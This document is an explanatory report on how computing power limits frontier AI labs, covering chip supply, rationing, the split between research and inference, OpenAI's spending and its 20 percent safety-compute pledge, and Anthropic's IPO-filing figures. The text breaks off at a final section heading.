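# Computing power as the limit on frontier AI labs, and how new model releases add to the demand for it

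## What it means for computing power to limit an AI lab

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that AI companies use to build and run their models. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Each lab uses the same stock of chips for research and for serving customers, and in 2025 and 2026 the leading labs said they had too few for everything they wanted to do. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's subscribers were hitting usage limits on its Claude models, and OpenAI had begun shutting down Sora, its video generator.

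Most software companies never run into this kind of limit. Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* A heavy user of an office suite costs the provider hardly more than a light one, but someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A lab with ten times as many users, each using the model ten times as much, needs close to a hundred times the compute.

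*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent capacity from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips, but those companies also need chips for advertising systems and outside cloud customers.

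### The claims on one stock of chips

A lab uses a great deal of computing before the final training run, the single large run that produces the model it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the uses of this earlier computing, including experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for other models to learn from) and whole models that a lab trains but never releases. Using the share-offering documents of two smaller Chinese developers, they estimate that final runs made up about 23 percent of spending on R&D compute at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The error bars are wide because the cost of each run is an estimate, but both companies spent most of the money on computing other than the final runs.

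Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and labs count and bill use by the token. A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through the whole model (Zhu, 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*). An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It has to read the results of each step before taking the next, so one task can use far more tokens than a chat reply.

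Labs use inference to serve their own staff as well as customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, counts a lab's internal coding and research agents as a use of compute separate from training, evaluation and outside customers. The more useful distinction is therefore between R&D compute, which covers experiments, data generation, training runs and internal use, and the compute that serves customers. Heim makes much the same distinction.

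A lab can, to some extent, move chips between training and serving customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the filing for its share sale, as quoted in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. Chips are hard to move out of pre-training, the long first stage of a training run, because it takes months of planning and a reserved block of hardware. A lab that takes chips from that block halfway through to serve a rush of customers delays the run.

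### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

No lab uses only one type of chip, which makes fleets hard to compare. The usual unit of comparison is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed as a given fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases this on the H100's on-paper rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By this measure, Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

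Companies also state compute in gigawatts of electrical power, because a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. The conversion depends on the chip. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, a gigawatt of H100s is roughly 0.7 million H100e, and a gigawatt of GB200s is about 1.2 million. The whole building, including cooling, can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment alone, so it also matters which of the two a company means.

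OpenAI's computing power has grown at very different rates in the two units. It has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold rise. Epoch AI estimates that the same fleet grew about seventeenfold in H100e, to 1.74 million (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), because the newer chips do more work per watt. Neither unit converts directly into customers served. Zhu notes that at the settings labs use for live chat, the speed at which a chip reads its memory limits how fast it can write out a response, and peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to memory speed.

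### Why the stock is slow to grow

When a lab runs short of chips, the shortage mostly results from orders it placed the year before. Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and says that this base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). By 30 June 2026, the company had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

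The delay comes from the supply chain for chips and data centres. According to Heim, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and could not keep it about 80 percent busy, so it does not expand just because a customer hopes to need more chips. Memory makers lack the clean-room space to expand quickly. Data centres also need power, and gas turbine makers, after a decade of flat sales, have been no more willing than TSMC to multiply their output on request.

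A lab can still add computing power within weeks if another company has already built the capacity and is willing to rent it out. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the large Colossus data centres, agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and the capacity came online over May and June. Willison (2026) reproduces the relevant passage from SpaceX's share-offering filing. Such deals move existing chips from one user to another, so they do little to increase the industry's total supply.

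### Rationing

When demand exceeds supply, AI labs more often respond by rationing use through caps, queues or refusals than with the textbook response, a higher price. Sellers set prices for model access by policy, as round numbers. Zhu found that on one large marketplace, on 31 October 2026, the median price for slower or deferred service was half the standard price and the median price for priority service was double, and these ratios do not change as computing fleets fill up or empty. In a shortage, sellers change the rate limit instead.

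According to Heim, the companies would rather cap use than raise prices because they want everybody to be able to try the product. Flat monthly subscriptions also encourage caps, because a subscriber who pays $20 regardless of use has no reason to hold back. In the sample in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), the most common form of pricing was a subscription with a usage quota, which 16 of 29 products built around AI used.

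If quotas are the normal way to package AI services, as that last figure suggests, a cap does not by itself prove a shortage. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a seller offers everyone the same product and uses caps alone to separate customers with urgent needs from the rest, charging less per unit as the cap rises. A cap that a lab tightens at busy hours, soon after a surge in use, is much better evidence that the lab is short of chips.

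### When a limit binds

Compute limits an AI lab when the lab would do something it now forgoes if it could get slightly more compute on current terms. If the lab could buy more at the current price but declines because the extra compute would be worth less than it costs, compute is merely expensive. A lab can have a huge compute bill in either case.

The shadow price of compute is what one more unit would be worth to a lab, which may differ from the contract price. Compute limits the lab when the shadow price is above the market price and the lab still cannot get more. If the lab can rent as much as it wants, it will keep renting until the shadow price falls to the market price, at which point compute is still an expense but no longer a limit.

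Real cases fall between the two. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic called these significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, and it still reported more demand than it could serve. A company that pays such a premium must expect the extra compute to be worth at least that much to it, so the purchase gives evidence about its shadow price that a statement about scarcity could not.

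### Dividing a fixed stock

A lab that has to split its chips between research and customers does best when the last unit of compute is worth the same in each use. If the last unit given to customers were worth more than the last unit given to research, the lab could gain by shifting compute from research to customers until the two values were equal.

A small example puts numbers on this. A lab has C = 100 units of compute, of which R go to research and I to inference, and it tries to make

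a·ln(R) + b·ln(I)

as large as possible, subject to R + I = C. The weights a and b stand for how much the lab cares about each use, and the logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth a/R in research and b/I in inference. Setting the two equal gives R = C·a/(a + b) and I = C·b/(a + b), with a shadow price of (a + b)/C. With a = 60 and b = 40 the lab chooses R = 60 and I = 40, and the shadow price is 1.0.

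Now the lab releases a model that customers like so much that b doubles to 80, while the chips stay as they were.

| Situation | C | R | I | One more unit in research | One more unit in inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After it, old split | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After it, best split | 100 | 43 | 57 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| After it, larger stock | 140 | 60 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

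Research loses about 17 units, more than a quarter of its compute, even though the lab values it exactly as before, because the chips have become worth more for serving customers. To keep R at 60 and still serve customers fully, the lab would need 140 units. If it could rent extra units at a price of 1.2, it would rent about 17 and settle at R = 50 and I = 67. Compute would then be expensive, but the limit would no longer bind. If nobody has any to rent, the shadow price stays at 1.4.

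The example leaves out several things, including time. Research today produces the model that customers pay for next year, so a is a guess about a future b. Research can also reduce the compute that inference needs. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an older analysis, uses the rule of thumb that ten times more training compute can give the same quality of answer with ten times less inference compute. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then do as well with 10 for each, and the analysis concludes that the two amounts should end up roughly comparable. That argument assumes that the lab knows its future demand, but in practice it has to buy capacity before it knows.

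The example also ignores how demand changes over the day. On one public marketplace that Zhu examined, token volume at the busiest hour was 2.6 times that at the quietest, and a fleet sized for that peak would be about 31 percent idle on average. A lab cannot save idle chip time for later, but it can use it for research. A source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. However, work that needs thousands of chips running together for weeks is hard to fit into those gaps.

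The example also leaves out safety research. Gan models it as a third claim on compute, and his scenario assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The result also depends on the choice of curve. In his model the pace of research follows the square root of its compute, so halving the compute still leaves about 71 percent of the pace. A lab that believed this would be tempted to take compute from research during a shortage. With the logarithm in the example, doubling the output of every inference chip leaves the best split unchanged. Real customers may respond to cheaper tokens with much more use or only a little more.

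### Where the demand for inference comes from

The jump in b needs an explanation, and it helps to break the demand for inference into four factors:

inference compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

A new release can change how many users there are, how many tasks each one brings, and how many tokens each task takes. A better model draws new users, sometimes in large numbers within hours. Existing users give it more tasks because it can do jobs its predecessor failed at. Tokens per task rise when the model works as an agent or thinks for longer before answering, and fall when it needs fewer attempts.

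Compute per token depends on the size of the model and the speed the lab promises. A bigger model takes more processing for every token. Chips serve many requests together in a batch, and a larger batch yields more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. A lab that promises quick replies must therefore keep its batches small, so each token it produces uses capacity that could have produced more than one token at a slower speed.

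The lab still has some control over these last two factors after the release. For instance, ChatGPT's default mode determines whether a question needs a large model and long thought or only a quick answer from a model that uses less computing power.

Launch announcements rarely separate the number of tokens a task uses from the cost of each token. Anthropic said that a task costs about 40 percent less on Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than on Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and "while preserving our margins", according to Tom's Hardware. If the margins held, the compute for each task must have become cheaper too, but customers cannot tell from their bills whether the model used fewer tokens or cheaper ones.

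Because the factors multiply, growth in some can cancel a large efficiency gain in another. Suppose a release halves compute per token, while users increase by 25 percent, tasks per user increase by 60 percent, and tokens per task double. The lab then needs 1.25 × 1.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 times as much inference compute as before, the same jump as from b = 40 to b = 80. If the other three factors had stayed the same, it would have needed half as much as before.

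## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: experiments, training runs, customers and a safety pledge

In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on R&D compute as on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $0.5 billion, other R&D compute about $4.5 billion and inference $1.8 billion. Because OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, the total of about $6.8 billion covers roughly all the compute it had.

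### How Epoch AI arrived at the figures

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, as described by reporters at The Information and The New York Times. Training compute came to $3 billion and inference to $1.8 billion. Research compute appeared as a $1 billion charge, amortized over "multiple years", so OpenAI booked only part of the cost in the year it spent the money. Epoch AI did not know the amortization schedule and assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending. It also does not know how OpenAI separates training from research, so it adds the two together as $5 billion of R&D compute. The sum would be $6 billion on a three-year schedule and $4 billion with no amortization.

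The documents gave no cost for the final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it model by model. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025, because labs train models some months before making them public. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it calculated the cost from the cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips), the run length (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Values near the middle of those ranges, say 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $375 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the half billion dollars.

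For the smaller models, Epoch AI started from the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a chip's work. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ relevant operations per second, and a training run gets perhaps a quarter of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, needs about 22 million chip-hours and costs roughly $44 million at $2 an hour. Some of the ranges are very wide. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one.

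The spending totals include a projection for the last quarter, because OpenAI wrote the documents before the year was over. The $1.8 billion for inference also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models inside its own products. As its main check, Epoch AI compared the $1.8 billion with about $3.7 billion of revenue, which implies a plausible margin of around 50 percent.

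Leaked audited accounts, first reported in 2026 in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, provide a better check on Epoch AI's estimate. They put OpenAI's 2024 cost of revenue at $2.65 billion and its R&D expense at $7.81 billion. Both are larger than Epoch AI's compute figures, as expected, since R&D expense includes salaries as well as chips. The accounts are consistent with the estimate but do not show how OpenAI split its compute.

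### Why final runs take so little

In Denain and Wu's 2026 comparison, final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, roughly 23 percent of MiniMax's and 12 percent of Z.ai's. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over periods of about a year. Final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

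A lab has good reason to spend this way, because a final run ties up a huge number of chips for months and a design mistake can waste all of that compute. Researchers therefore test ideas at small scale first and move the promising ones up. Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas at 1 percent of the size of the final run, the best 20 at 10 percent, and two complete candidates at full size. The tests use 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 times as much compute as the final run, which is then only a sixth of the total. Generating synthetic data and training models that are never released use more compute still.

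Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, released in 2025, took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but probably more over its whole development, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

If exploration takes most of the R&D compute, a company that follows the leaders should need less exploration, because it can read their publications or train on their models' output, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. Followers should therefore put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

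The MiniMax figure is also uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent. That number is too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo, but it shows that the gap between the companies is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

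These are all shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic actually performed would be somewhat larger.

### What a researcher loses when chips are short

Because experiments take most of the R&D budget, a compute shortage mostly affects them. A research group with less compute can run fewer experiments, make each one smaller, or stop the unpromising ones sooner. Running fewer experiments leaves some ideas untested. Small experiments may mislead, because a technique that helps a small model can fail to help a large one. Stopping early discards any experiments that would have succeeded later.

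How much these losses matter depends on how much compute a good idea needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 published techniques used in pre-training two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, it estimates the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Many of the techniques needed very little compute. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with experiments that trained each model on a single machine. The machine's eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

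Barnett concluded that government caps on compute alone probably would not slow AI progress dramatically. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the 36 techniques, as would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Such techniques can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

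This is limited reassurance for a lab short of compute. Barnett counted only the experiments that made it into the papers, not the failures before them, and his count also misses much of the later work of proving a technique at scale. Failed experiments and work at scale are among the reasons final training runs make up a minority of OpenAI's compute spending. He also left out closed models and anything done after pre-training. Among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If that continued to 2028, the typical new technique would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the typical hardware would be about 1,000 H100s.

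Barnett expects researchers to adapt when compute is scarce by running smaller experiments and halting them earlier. They might also turn to ideas that need less compute to develop. His data come from years when compute was relatively abundant at the leading labs, so they cannot show how well these adaptations work.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

More or better researchers might compensate for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labor can replace compute. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips, but the same measure matters to any lab short of compute.

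That quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises 1 percent relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds up the work. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from

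ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

This baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

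Their alternative model starts from the thought that what researchers need is experiments close to the size of the leading models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a lab can afford,

E = x · (research compute / training compute),

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. With research compute at a third of training compute and reliable extrapolation from runs a thousandth of full size (x = 1,000), a lab can afford about 333 experiments. If the next training run is ten times larger and research compute stays put, it can afford 33. In this frontier-experiments model the estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

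Whitfill and Wu trace the disagreement to prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages and labs used much more of it per researcher, which suggests they were substituting compute for labor. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and labs kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they needed them.

The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Nobody has a record of these labs' research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that trained each lab's published models and assumed that research compute was one third of that at every company in every year. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But according to Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute that year as on its final training runs. Part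 of the gap is a difference in definitions, since Epoch AI's figure for other R&D compute includes things like synthetic data. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, it would do no harm, because only the constant would change. But the MiniMax and Z.ai figures suggest that the ratio varies between companies.

The assumption is a bigger problem in the frontier-experiments model. There it amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the almost perfect fit (R² = 0.98). The baseline result has a different weakness: when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements rather than substitutes. They describe their robustness tests as qualitatively similar to the main results, but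 that description doesn't fit this test well.

The two models have opposite implications for a lab deciding whether to take chips from research. On the baseline figure, clever experimental design would make up for some of the lost chips, while on the frontier-experiments figure researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Barnett's catalogue suggests that both could be true at different stages, because researchers start testing ideas on a few chips but need thousands to decide whether to build them into a flagship model. Epoch AI found that most R&D money goes on work outside the final training runs. This fits a need for large experiments a little better, though labs with plenty of cash might simply run more experiments than they need.

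### Should training and customers get equal shares?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. A leading model of the time trained on something like 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Training such a model therefore took nearly as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, tried to explain this match and argued that training and inference should get roughly equal compute.

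His reason is the trade-off from the earlier example of the lab that moves from 1 and 100 units to 10 and 10. In general, let a lab increase training compute T by β factors of ten and cut inference compute I by α factors of ten without its users noticing any change in quality. Moving a small step t along this trade-off makes the total bill

T · 10^(βt) + I · 10^(−αt).

At the split with the lowest total, a small step in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at t = 0 must be zero. This requires βT = αI, which makes training's share of the total α/(α + β). With an even trade-off (α = β), training and inference each get half. If a tenfold increase in training cuts inference a hundredfold, training should get two thirds. The shares differ by a factor of ten or more only when the trade-off is extremely lopsided, and the techniques known at the time did not support such a trade-off.

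OpenAI's 2024 spending can be used as a test, but the result depends on which spending counts as training. The last column gives the trade-off that would make each split the cheapest.

| What counts as training | Training | Inference | Training's share | Factors of ten saved in inference per factor of ten in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $0.5bn | $1.8bn | 22% | 0.3 |
| The "training" item in the investor documents | $3bn | $1.8bn | 63% | 1.7 |
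| All R&D compute | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | 2.8 |

In every version, the two uses are within a factor of four of each other, which is consistent with Erdil's loose claim that neither should dwarf the other. The data fit the exact claim of an even split poorly, and they can't even establish which use gets too much. The first row is closest to what the argument describes, since the trade-off concerns the compute that goes into a particular model. Inference is well ahead in that row, and adding Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models would widen the gap. An earlier Epoch AI analysis observed that running a model over its lifetime often costs far more than training it.

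Experiments are the main thing Erdil's model leaves out. An experiment may yield a technique that reduces the compute needed to train and run several later models, so its value doesn't depend on the inference costs of any one product. A company whose sales are growing quickly will also spend on research in proportion to the customers it expects in two years, so its R&D spending will look too large for the customers it has this year. Erdil notes that the known ways of saving inference compute may run out, in which case his conclusion fails and a lab with enough customers would use most of its compute to serve them, however well it optimised.

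### OpenAI's spending since 2024

OpenAI was a much smaller company in 2024. Its cloud bill more than doubled in 2025, and the leaked accounts show roughly how the company spent the money.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending | $6.8bn | $16.3bn | Press reports collected by Epoch AI |
| R&D expense, including salaries | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | Leaked accounts, in TechSpot |
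| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.5bn | Leaked accounts, in TechSpot |
| Power of the chips in use, end of year | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | OpenAI, in Epoch AI |

The Financial Times checked the documents and reported total spending of $34 billion against $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. If all of that were compute, R&D would have taken about 64 percent in 2025, down from about 74 percent in 2024. Some of the money may have paid for other things, such as the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft under their partnership, which would make the share of compute that served customers smaller. OpenAI also rented from other providers. Still, the two payments come close to the reported cloud bill, and R&D is the larger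 part on any reading. Anthropic's split looks similar, as Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of its compute went to R&D in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget and seven times what it spent in 2024. There is no comparable split of the 2026 total. A commitment is weaker evidence than an audited account, but the order of magnitude is clear.

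### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI once made a public promise about how it would divide its compute. On 5 July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

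The phrase "secured to date" makes this a fixed amount, and OpenAI's fleet was about to grow very fast. If OpenAI had secured roughly the 0.2 gigawatts it was using at the end of 2023, a fifth of that would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7 percent of its fleet at the end of 2024 and 2 percent at the end of 2025. The real amount could be larger, because "secured" may include capacity under contract that had not yet arrived. It could also be smaller in any one year, if OpenAI meant to provide the 20 percent in four annual parts. The announcement did not clarify either point.

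Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, even though the team never used close to the promised amount. A member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account. These sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree with one another and with Leike's public statement.

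Altman first responded that Leike was right and the company had "a lot more to do". That summer, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had promised at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the point on X at the start of August but left out the words "secured to date".

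The original announcement gives some support to both sides. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which fits Kwon's reading, but it introduced the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, and the people on that team evidently took the compute to be theirs. Neither Kwon nor Altman gave a figure for how much compute safety work had received, so outsiders could not check the broader reading either. The timing probably made things worse for the team, because the refusals came in its first ten months, when the promised amount was still a large share of OpenAI's chips and every other group wanted them too.

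## Anthropic's accounts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI had to estimate the split of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from leaked totals, but Anthropic published its own figures on 26 October 2026, in the registration statement that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. At most 27 percent of that spending went to serving paying customers.

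| Anthropic, first half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Reported by Anthropic |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Reported by Anthropic |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Reported by Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
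| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| The same, as a share of all compute | 51% | 66% | Calculated from the rows above |

US securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but generally not of the half-year accounts, so the half-year figures are best treated as reported and unaudited. The full-year revenue for 2025, which should be audited, was $4.59 billion according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). The full-year compute bill of $7.3 billion comes from The Wall Street Journal's report on a draft, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

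Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which had little to do with chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge that grew with Anthropic's valuation. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. In the second quarter, the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

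### Where free use and internal use appear

Anthropic's three main kinds of cost all involve compute. Cost of revenue is the inference that paying customers use. Research and development is mostly compute for training and experiments, and also includes the compute that Anthropic's own staff and agents use. Sales and marketing covers the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. Free access to Claude is not part of cost of revenue, and Tom's Hardware could only give an upper limit for what it costs.

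The R&D estimate is a minimum because it is what remains after subtracting cost of revenue and that ceiling from the total. If free access cost nothing, R&D's share would be 73 percent instead of 66. It could be higher still if cost of revenue includes anything besides compute.

Epoch AI's outside estimate that R&D made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 is fairly consistent with these accounts. Gan calculates from the filing that at least 62 percent of that spending went to something other than paying customers, including free users.

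R&D also accounted for most of the growth in compute spending. Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. About $1.4 billion of the increase went to serving paying customers, and at least $4.7 billion, or 71 percent, went to training, research and internal use.

### Why revenue per dollar of compute rose

Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Published figures are enough to calculate this ratio for two of the four quarters in between. Understanding AI (2026) gives revenue for the first two quarters of 2026, and Gan gives compute expense for the second quarter of each year. The other figures are approximate because they are calculated by subtraction or from the growth rates in Hindustan Times.

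| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.37bn | $0.94bn | $0.40 |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | $0.57 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.39 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.56bn | $2.08 |

The ratio is the product of two others:

revenue / compute = (revenue / serving cost) × (serving cost / compute)

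For the first half of 2025 this gives 1.14 × 0.438 = 0.50, and for the first half of 2026 it gives 6.84 × 0.266 = 1.82. The second factor fell because a smaller share of compute went to paying customers. The whole rise came from the first factor, as each dollar spent on serving customers brought in six times as much revenue as a year earlier.

Anthropic says the chips it was using in the spring of 2026 were ones it had ordered 12 to 18 months earlier, when quarterly revenue was well under $1 billion, and that their cost did not rise when demand surged. This explains the timing of the sixfold gain but only part of its size, because filling idle chips can raise revenue only so much. In Zhu's marketplace example, chips were idle about 31 percent of the time, and filling all of that time would raise revenue by a factor of about 1.45.

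Unless Anthropic's serving chips were used far less than that in early 2025, other causes must account for a factor of about four. Tokens may have become cheaper to produce, and customers may have moved to more expensive models. Businesses that pay by the token may also have become a larger share of customers. They supplied about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

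### One pool, and more demand than it can meet

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides how to divide it among them. According to Gan, the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic also says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

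Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has a motive to tell investors that it could have sold more. But it is also legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, so the claim deserves more weight than the same remark in an interview. Other facts in the filing support the claim, because they show that Anthropic was not short of money. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, against a half-year compute bill of $9 billion, according to thezvi. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs.

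Compute was therefore a binding limit on Anthropic, which would have used more on current terms if it could have got it. Its customers also faced a shortage because they were competing for chips with Anthropic's own researchers, who had most of them.

### Why research kept most of the chips

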